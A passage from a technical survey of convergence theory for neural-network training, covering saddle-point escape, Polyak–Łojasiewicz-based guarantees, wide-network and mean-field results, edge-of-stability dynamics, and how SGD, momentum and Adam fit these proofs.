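| equal to v₁ and v₂ | 0 |
| both along the bisector of v₁ and v₂, lengths adding up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| both opposite to the bisector, lengths adding up to 0.097 | 0.657 |
| one along the bisector (length 1.51), one opposite (0.097) | 0.086 |
| both 29° from the bisector, tilted out of the teachers' plane in opposite directions, length 0.85 | 0.074 |

A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.659. Every row except the first contains only strict saddles. The last row exists only for d ≥ 3, where the tilt can be in any direction perpendicular to the plane.

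The saddle that matters most in training is the symmetric one, where both students sit on the bisector with length 0.755. Its Hessian has these curvatures:

- −0.60 when the students move apart within the plane, each towards a different teacher
- −0.30 when they move apart along a direction perpendicular to the plane
- 0 when one student grows and the other shrinks by the same amount, since this leads to another saddle in the same row
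- positive values when they move together

Before the escape theorem can be applied, the proof has to show that almost no flow drives a student vector to zero, because the loss is C² only where neither student vector is zero. The proof describes the shrinking vector by its length and direction and slows down time in proportion to the length. The flow then extends to length zero, where it has rest points, and it expands volume near all but two of them. A set of starts with positive volume can't stay near a rest point where the flow expands volume, because the set's volume would grow without limit inside a small region. The two exceptions, where one student matches a teacher and the other points directly away from the other teacher, need a second, finer rescaling.

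With that, all four conditions hold, and the flow converges to the teachers' weights from almost every start, whatever its scale.

### Collapse, then split

The proof for almost every start doesn't show how long gradient flow takes, but its paths from small starts are well understood. While the students are short, they barely affect each other, and each turns towards the direction that correlates best with the teacher's output. This direction is the bisector if the angle between the teachers is below about 127.5°. A student's direction changes at a speed inversely proportional to its length, so both students line up with the bisector almost at once. Then they grow, and the sum of their lengths approaches 1.51 exponentially. The network is then close to the symmetric saddle, and its two neurons are nearly identical.

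The small difference between them decides when they separate. If both have length ρ, the in-plane gap grows at the rate 0.60 × 0.755/ρ. It therefore grows faster while the students are short, and settles to exponential growth at rate 0.60 near the saddle. Write λ for this final rate, r for the average initial length of the students and a for their initial gap along the line from one teacher to the other. The escape time is then

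(1/λ) ln(r^λ/a)

up to a bounded error. For random weights with standard deviation s, a is about s and r is about s√d, so the time is

(1/λ − 1) ln(1/s) + ½ ln d

plus a constant. Going from 100 dimensions to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 units of time. In simulations with s = 0.0001, the fitted coefficients of ln d were 0.48 and 0.55, and the time from escape to the global minimum hardly depended on d.

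The theorem behind this formula assumes that the student vectors start small, with similar lengths and particular signs for some of their components. A random start meets the length and sign conditions with a probability that doesn't vanish as d grows but isn't close to 1. Proving a time bound that holds with high probability from a random start is still an open problem.

The global result is narrow in other ways. It assumes infinitely many Gaussian inputs, and a finite sample could create minima that the average loss lacks, as happens in robust phase retrieval. It also fixes the students' output weights at 1. The landscape is worse for larger networks, since Safran and Shamir found spurious local minima when both networks had six neurons.

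### Proofs that never meet a saddle

Most global convergence theorems for larger networks avoid all this by choosing a start from which the flow never comes near a saddle. They usually rest on one inequality. Suppose that f is never negative and that for some μ > 0 (now a rate, not Łojasiewicz's exponent)

‖∇f‖² ≥ μf

This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Along the flow f' = −‖∇f‖² ≤ −μf, so

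f(θ(t)) ≤ e^(−μt) f(θ(0))

The inequality rules out saddles and spurious minima because any point with zero gradient must have zero loss. It is also Łojasiewicz's inequality with exponent ½, so by the earlier bound on the remaining length, the whole path is at most 2√(f(θ(0))/μ) long.

No network loss with a saddle satisfies the inequality everywhere. But the flow only needs it along its path, and the bound on the length shows how far the path can go. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, turned this into a criterion that involves only the neighbourhood of the start. If the inequality holds with constant μ in a ball of radius r around θ₀ and

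4f(θ₀) < r²μ

then the flow never leaves the ball and converges exponentially fast to a point with zero loss. Such a point doesn't have to be known in advance, since its existence is part of the conclusion. Gradient descent with a small enough step size converges too.

The two-weight network shows what the criterion gains and loses. There ‖∇f‖² = 2(w₁² + w₂²)f, so μ is twice the smallest value of w₁² + w₂² in the ball. Choosing the best radius turns the criterion into

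|w₁w₂ − 1| < (w₁² + w₂²)/4

The start (4, −0.5) passes, and its loss falls at least as fast as e^(−8t). The start (0.5, 0.5) fails, even though the flow from there goes straight to a minimum. The escape theorem covers every start except those on the line w₁ = −w₂, but it does not give a convergence rate.

In deep linear networks, a similar idea is to start with a lower loss than at any saddle. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018), by Arora, Cohen and colleagues, assumes that the layers are nearly balanced and that their initial product is closer to the target matrix than any rank-deficient matrix is, by some margin. Gradient descent then converges to a global minimum exponentially fast at any depth, and the paper gives examples of failure when either assumption is dropped. It also cites a 2018 result by Ohad Shamir that with ordinary independent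 random weights, the number of steps can be exponential in the depth. *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) shows that wide networks avoid this problem, proving convergence from random starts when the width of the hidden layers is nearly proportional to the depth.

### Wide networks and the tangent kernel

For a nonlinear network with squared error, let e be the vector of errors on the n training examples and let H be the n×n matrix whose entries are the dot products ∇g(xᵢ)·∇g(xⱼ), where g(x) is the network's output and the gradients are with respect to the weights. H is the tangent kernel. With f = ½‖e‖², the gradient of f is the sum of eᵢ∇g(xᵢ), so

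‖∇f‖² = eᵀHe ≥ 2λ_min(H) f

The inequality therefore holds wherever H has no zero eigenvalue, which requires at least as many weights as examples.

In a network with m hidden neurons and an output scaled by 1/√m, each entry of H is an average over neurons, and at a random start it is close to a fixed value. The bound on the path length doesn't grow with m, so when the movement is spread over m neurons, each one moves by only about 1/√m. For large m, H therefore hardly changes and the inequality holds throughout training. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists the widths that earlier proofs needed. One proof for shallow ReLU networks needs a width of order n⁶, which is about 5 × 10²⁸ neurons for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Some later proofs, for smooth activations, need a width of order n. Because the neurons barely move,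 these proofs describe networks that fit the data without learning new features.

Chatterjee applies the theorem to networks of any fixed width and depth, assuming smooth increasing activations and linearly independent inputs. Gradient flow starts with zero weights in the first layer, positive weights in the middle layers and large weights in the last. The positive signs prevent products of weights from cancelling, which keeps H away from zero. But linearly independent inputs require at least as many input dimensions as examples, so the assumption allows at most 784 examples from MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. Chatterjee says the theorem doesn't cover ordinary practice, where examples far outnumber dimensions.

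Jakhmola's own theorem states that for almost any data and starting point, the loss decays exponentially once there are at least as many weights as training outputs. But the decay rate is set by the smallest eigenvalue of H over a finite training time T, and that eigenvalue can tend to zero as T grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss reaches zero. The single sigmoid neuron with two data points has two weights and two outputs, yet its loss never goes below 0.5, because H degenerates as w₁ diverges. The extension to ReLU networks is wrong as stated. One ReLU neuron with an output weight and one example also has enough weights, but its loss never changes if the neuron starts inactive on that example.

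### Infinitely many neurons

In 2018, Lenaic Chizat and Francis Bach took a different approach, in which the neurons do move. They defined the network's output as the average of m hidden neurons and let m go to infinity. The state of the network is then a probability distribution over possible neurons. The output is linear in this distribution, so the loss is convex in it, and mixing a distribution with a better one always lowers the loss.

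Convexity alone doesn't make the flow reach a global minimum, because the flow can only move neurons, not mix distributions. If all the neurons start at the same place, they stay together forever. But if a distribution isn't optimal, there is normally some region of parameter space in which neurons would keep growing and lowering the loss. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) calls this an escape region. If the initial distribution covers the whole parameter space, some neurons remain in every such region at all times, because the flow never tears or flattens the space. If the flow converged to a distribution that isn't optimal, the neurons in its escape region would grow and push the network away from it, which is a contradiction. This is also an escape argument, but it relies on the spread of the neurons instead of a random start.

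The argument proves that if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. Convergence itself is an assumption, the second condition on the checklist. Łojasiewicz's theorem guarantees convergence for finitely many weights, but a distribution is infinite-dimensional, and neurons could also drift to infinity. The 2026 paper keeps the assumption and extends the conclusion to finite networks. For any tolerance, there is a width beyond which gradient flow gets within that tolerance of the loss's infimum, but the theorem doesn't say how large the width must be. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* notes that earlier proofs of this kind for teachers with several ReLU neurons needed a width exponential in the problem's size.

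## Do the guarantees hold for the algorithms used in practice?

The proofs so far cover gradient flow, or gradient descent with exact gradients on a smooth loss. In practice, people usually train networks with Adam rather than plain gradient descent, using large steps and small random batches, and often with activations that make the loss non-smooth. Each of these differences invalidates a different part of the proofs.

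### When gradient descent follows the flow

As the first section noted, the step size that keeps gradient descent close to the flow can shrink exponentially with the length T of the run. Elkabetz and Cohen show that it need not shrink if the loss is strongly convex, shrinks like 1/T if the loss is only convex, and shrinks like e^(−mT) if the curvature can be as low as −m.

The curvature of a deep network's loss has no lower bound over all weights, but it can be bounded below along the flow from a small start, because that flow keeps the layers balanced. The three-weight network has curvature −a at its saddle (a, 0, 0), for any a > 0. If all three weights equal w, however, the curvatures are 5w⁴ − 2w and w − w⁴, and neither falls below −0.70 between w = 0 and w = 1. Elkabetz and Cohen prove bounds of this kind for fully connected and convolutional networks whose activations are linear or ReLU-like.

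They use this to extend a result about gradient flow to gradient descent. For a deep linear network with one output and at least two inputs, trained with squared error on suitably normalised data, gradient descent from a small random balanced start gets within any tolerance of the global minimum with probability one. The result requires at least two inputs because with one input, as in the three-weight network, half the balanced starts lead to the saddle.

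This theorem allows only tiny step sizes, about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ for three layers, an initial product of size 0.2 at right angles to the target, and a tolerance of 0.01. Elkabetz and Cohen used 0.001 in their MNIST experiments, and making the steps up to 20 times smaller barely changed the path. So gradient descent can track the flow at step sizes far larger than the theory covers, at least on small networks.

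### The edge of stability

As the second section showed, gradient descent overshoots by more at every step near a minimum where the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the network's loss, exceeds 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness while training with exact gradients. The sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, which is 200 for a step size of 0.01. The iterates then began to oscillate and the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, while the loss went up and down over short periods and fell over long ones. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached 300.

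Steps small enough to avoid this regime are impractical on standard image networks. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness along the flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Stable training would need a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16 took 329 steps. Sharpness rises less for wide networks, shallow networks and easy tasks.

For many networks, gradient descent followed the flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/η and then left it. For a deep linear network and a Transformer, it did not follow the flow closely even before that.

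The two-weight network shows what can happen next. At a minimum, where w₁w₂ = 1, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². The flow from (3, 0) keeps w₁² − w₂² equal to 9 and ends at (3.02, 0.33), where the sharpness is 9.2. Gradient descent with η = 0.25 is unstable at any sharpness above 8, so it can't settle there. It does this instead:

| Step | w₁ | w₂ | loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
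| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.77 | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2.41 | −0.03 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| limit | 2.34 | 0.43 | 0 |

Each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²(w₁w₂ − 1)², so the weights move towards flatter minima whenever the error is large. The final sharpness is 5.7, well below 2/η = 8. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that simple problems such as matrix factorisation often end well below 2/η, whereas neural networks end just below it. They construct a simple function that reproduces the smaller gap and prove why it occurs there.

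The theorem about strict saddles still holds with large steps. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* proves it for any C² loss and almost every step size. Proofs that rely on the loss never rising no longer apply, including the convergence proof for analytic losses, the guarantee for perturbed gradient descent and the results on deep linear networks from the last section. Large steps might also let gradient descent escape the traps at infinity. In the one-neuron example, the flow can't get from the bad side to the good one because the loss would have to rise by almost 0.5, but a large step might jump across.

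Another differential equation may describe this regime better than gradient flow. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen and Damian, 2024) derives a "central flow" that follows the average path of the oscillating iterates, and shows that it predicts long training runs accurately. The central flow isn't the gradient flow of the training loss, so the escape theorems would need new proofs for it.

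### Step sizes that change

Most training runs change the step size on a schedule. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to step sizes that vary over time, provided that their sum is infinite. On −y²/2, step k multiplies y by 1 + ηₖ. With ηₖ = 1/k, whose sum is infinite, the first n steps multiply y by n + 1, so a start at 10⁻⁶ reaches 1 after about a million steps. With ηₖ = 1/k², whose sum is finite, all the steps together multiply y by only about 3.7, so from the same start y converges to about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which isn't a stationary point.

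### Random minibatches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few random training examples at each step, so its estimate equals the true gradient plus noise with mean zero. Robin Pemantle proved in 1990 that if the noise pushes in every direction and the steps shrink suitably, such a process has probability zero of converging to a saddle whose Hessian is invertible. The theorem does not cover many saddles of neural networks, because they often form curves and surfaces, where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues.

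Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020), in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, extended the result to whole manifolds of strict saddles. Their theorem assumes that

- the loss is smooth, with a bounded and Lipschitz gradient;
- the set of points below any given loss level is bounded, and the gradient doesn't approach zero far from the origin;
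- the noise is bounded, and for some c > 0, the positive part of Z·u averages at least c for every unit vector u at every point;
- the step size at step k is proportional to 1/kᵖ for some p between 0 and 1 (1 included).

The conclusion holds for any starting point, even one exactly on the saddle, because the randomness now comes from the noise instead of the starting point.

Ordinary networks don't meet these assumptions. Without weight decay, the loss of a network with a hidden neuron isn't coercive. With weight decay, the loss grows quadratically in the weights, so its gradient is unbounded. *Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2023) removes the requirement that gradients and noise be bounded for two versions of SGD with momentum.

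The noise condition is harder to satisfy. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that it holds for generic losses that are sums of at least as many terms as there are parameters, but many networks have far more weights than training examples. Minibatch noise is a combination of differences between the gradients of single examples, so with n examples it spans at most n − 1 dimensions. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, at least 940,001 perpendicular directions get no noise.

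SGD can still escape saddle points without noise in every direction, since only noise along the escape directions matters. In 2018 Hadi Daneshmand and colleagues replaced the assumption of noise in every direction with an assumption of noise along the direction of most negative curvature. They found that the gradient noise of neural networks has a strong component along such directions.

Such noise, where present, also speeds up escape. Suppose SGD arrives exactly on the stable set near a saddle with curvature −1, and the noise along the escape direction has variance 1. Gradient flow from the same point would never escape. For SGD with η = 0.01, the variance of the displacement along the escape direction after time t is about 0.005(e^(2t) − 1), which reaches 1 at t = 2.65, or after about 265 steps.

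### Noise that vanishes at the saddle

In the two-weight network, the gradient for an example (x, y) is (w₁w₂x − y)x times the vector (w₂, w₁). This gradient is zero at the origin for every example, so the noise is also zero, and SGD that starts at this strict saddle stays there. Near the origin, the noise is proportional to the weights.

Noise of this kind can even make SGD converge to a stationary point that gradient descent would leave. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) proves this for a one-weight model. For example, suppose half the examples have the loss w²/2 and the other half −w². The average loss is −w²/4, which has a maximum at w = 0. Full gradient descent multiplies w by 1 + η/2 at each step, so it escapes from any starting point w ≠ 0. SGD with one example per step multiplies w by either 1 − η or 1 + 2η.

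With η = 1, these factors are 0 and 3. After t steps, w is 3ᵗ times its starting value with probability 2⁻ᵗ, and otherwise zero. The average of w grows like 1.5ᵗ, but SGD reaches the maximum with probability one. SGD also converges to the maximum from every start for any other η between 0.5 and about 1.28, because the product of the two factors then has absolute value below 1, so w shrinks over many steps.

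The example breaks two assumptions of the avoidance theorem, because the step size is constant and the noise vanishes at the stationary point. A step size below η = 0.5 is enough for SGD to escape the maximum, since the product of the factors is then above 1 and w grows in the long run, even though the noise still vanishes at 0. Adding noise that doesn't depend on w would also push SGD off the maximum.

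### Losses with kinks

*Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2022) proves an avoidance theorem for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output. The loss is the squared error integrated over an interval, and the target is a straight line that isn't flat. For almost every step size, gradient descent converges to most kinds of saddle only from a set of starting points with zero volume. The exceptions are saddles at which every neuron outputs zero on the whole interval and at least one has its kink exactly at an endpoint.

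Integrating over the interval smooths out most of the kinks in the loss, but the Hessian can still fail to exist at a saddle when a neuron's kink lies at an endpoint. For those saddles, Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek replace the step map with a smoother one that agrees with it along any run that converges there. They also prove a version of the center-stable manifold theorem that allows the map's Jacobian to be singular at the saddle.

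For the target y = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the loss at a non-global stationary point with no degenerate neurons can only be 1/(12(n + 1)⁴), where n is an even number no larger than the number of neurons. The possible losses are 0.083, 0.0010, 0.00013 and so on. At a loss of 0.083 the network outputs the constant ½, and at the others its output zigzags around the target. Every non-global local minimum has a loss of 0.083, with all neurons inactive on the interval.

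The theorem gives a global guarantee only at low loss. With an even number N of neurons, if gradient descent converges to a loss below 1/(12(N − 1)⁴), that loss is almost surely zero. For ten neurons the threshold is about 0.000013, so the guarantee applies only when the loss is already close to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover a finite data set, where no integral smooths the loss.

For more general losses with kinks, Davis and Drusvyatskiy define an *active strict saddle*. The kinks must lie along a smooth surface through the stationary point, the loss must rise sharply on either side of the surface, and it must curve downwards along the surface. The function |x| − y² has an active strict saddle at the origin, where the surface is the line x = 0. A proximal method, which moves from p to the point q that minimises f(q) + ‖q − p‖²/(2μ), reduces |x| by μ per step until x is zero. Each step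 also divides y by 1 − 2μ, so the method escapes unless y starts at zero. In Davis and Drusvyatskiy's counterexample from the second section, the slope away from the kink along the x-axis is proportional to |x|, so the loss does not rise sharply at the origin. *Avoiding strict saddle points of nonconvex regularized problems* (2024) gives the same reason for the definition, that negative curvature alone does not guarantee escape when the loss has kinks.

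Davis and Drusvyatskiy's theorem applies to weakly convex functions, which become convex when one adds a large enough quadratic. Their kinks can form creases, like the one in |x|, but not ridges, like the one in −|x|. In *Convergence guarantees for a class of non-convex and non-smooth optimization problems*, Khamaru and Wainwright (2018) study smooth functions minus convex ones, whose kinks are all ridges. They show that a subgradient method with a random start escapes strict saddles for a large class of such functions.

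ReLU networks have both kinds of kink, ridges and creases. The loss of the single ReLU neuron from earlier sections, (x₂ max(x₁, 0) − 1)², has a kink at x₁ = 0, where the slope in x₁ changes from 0 to −2x₂. The kink is a ridge if x₂ is positive and a crease if x₂ is negative, so the loss belongs to neither class.

### Coordinate steps, momentum and Adam

Coordinate descent updates one parameter, or one block of parameters, at a time. Song, Shen and Shi (2017), in *Block Coordinate Descent Only Converge to Minimizers*, prove that it avoids strict saddles from almost every start if it cycles through the blocks in a fixed order with a step size below 1/L. Each full cycle is a composition of several maps, so its derivative at the saddle is a matrix product that need not be symmetric. The hard part of the proof is showing that this product still has an eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1.

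Picking coordinates at random doesn't help coordinate descent leave a saddle, because every partial derivative is zero there. Which starting points lead to the saddle also depends on the order of the picks. Chen, Li and Li (2025), in *Randomized Coordinate Gradient Descent Almost Surely Escapes Strict Saddle Points*, therefore consider pairs of a starting point and a sequence of picks, and show that the pairs that lead to a strict saddle have measure zero. They assume a bounded Hessian that is invertible at every strict saddle, which again excludes curves of saddles.

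Momentum speeds up the escape. The heavy-ball method adds β times the previous move to each gradient step. Along a direction with curvature λ, its growth factors r solve

r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0

The left side equals ηλ at r = 1, so a negative λ always gives a root above 1. With λ = −1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the root is 1.32, compared with 1.1 for gradient descent. A displacement along this direction grows from 10⁻⁶ to 1 in about 52 steps, compared with 145 for gradient descent.

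*Almost Sure Saddle Avoidance of Stochastic Gradient Methods* shows that the stochastic versions of heavy ball and Nesterov's accelerated method almost surely avoid manifolds of strict saddles. Momentum methods also have their own edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found that, for heavy ball, the sharpness levels off at (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. With the same settings, it levels off at 136 for Nesterov's method.

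The standard center-stable manifold theorem doesn't apply directly to Adam, because Adam's update contains a square root that has no derivative at 0. Adam divides each coordinate's averaged gradient by √v + ε, where v is a running average of the squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant. If the weights converge to a stationary point, v approaches 0.

A rough calculation suggests that Adam with a constant step size rarely converges to any stationary point, including minima. With the usual settings (a step size of 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸), the effective step grows towards 0.001/10⁻⁸ = 100,000 as v, the running average of squared gradients, approaches zero. With the usual momentum of 0.9, any curvature above about 0.0004 then makes the iterates unstable, so they move away and v grows again. Adam would therefore avoid saddles in the limit nearly automatically, so this avoidance is little evidence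 of how well it trains.

A finite-time result is more informative for such a method. In 2019 Matthew Staib and colleagues proved that a version of RMSProp, a close relative of Adam without momentum, reaches an approximate second-order stationary point in a bounded number of steps. They argue that the rescaling makes the gradient noise near a stationary point more even across directions, which helps the method find a descent direction.

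### Weights that never settle

SGD with a constant step size has the same problem as Adam. Mertikopoulos and colleagues note that if the noise persists, its iterates don't converge anywhere. On y²/2 with noise of variance 1, a step size of 0.1 gives

y → 0.9y + 0.1 × noise

The variance of y settles at 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053, so the average loss levels off at 0.026. But y keeps moving, and the gradient's typical size stays at about 0.23 however long the run lasts.

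Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues reported the same pattern in large networks in 2022. When they trained an image classifier on ImageNet and a language model on Wikipedia text, the training loss stabilised, but the weights did not approach a point with zero gradient. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) also studies training in which the weights may never converge, although some quantities computed from the learned model can still settle into a fixed distribution.

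For such runs, a theorem that assumes the iterates converge is true but uninformative. Bounds on how long training stays near a saddle are still informative, as are statements about the distribution of the weights.

Shrinking the step size lets the weights converge to a limit again. Mertikopoulos and colleagues trained an image network with a constant step size, then switched to steps proportional to 1/k, and the training loss improved whenever they switched. But schedules used in practice end after a fixed number of steps, often with a step size near zero. Steps that small would stop the weights anywhere, so the fact that they stopped is not evidence of a stationary point.

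Searching for stationary points is also unreliable. A common method starts from a point on the training path and minimises the squared gradient norm. But for f(y) = y³/3 + y, the slope y² + 1 is smallest at y = 0, where it equals 1, so the search stops there even though the function has no stationary point. In 2020 Charles Frye and colleagues reported that such searches on neural networks often end in regions where the gradient isn't zero but its norm no longer decreases. They urged care in reading earlier studies that claimed to have found stationary points. The experimental case for saddles as the main obstacle rests partly on such searches.
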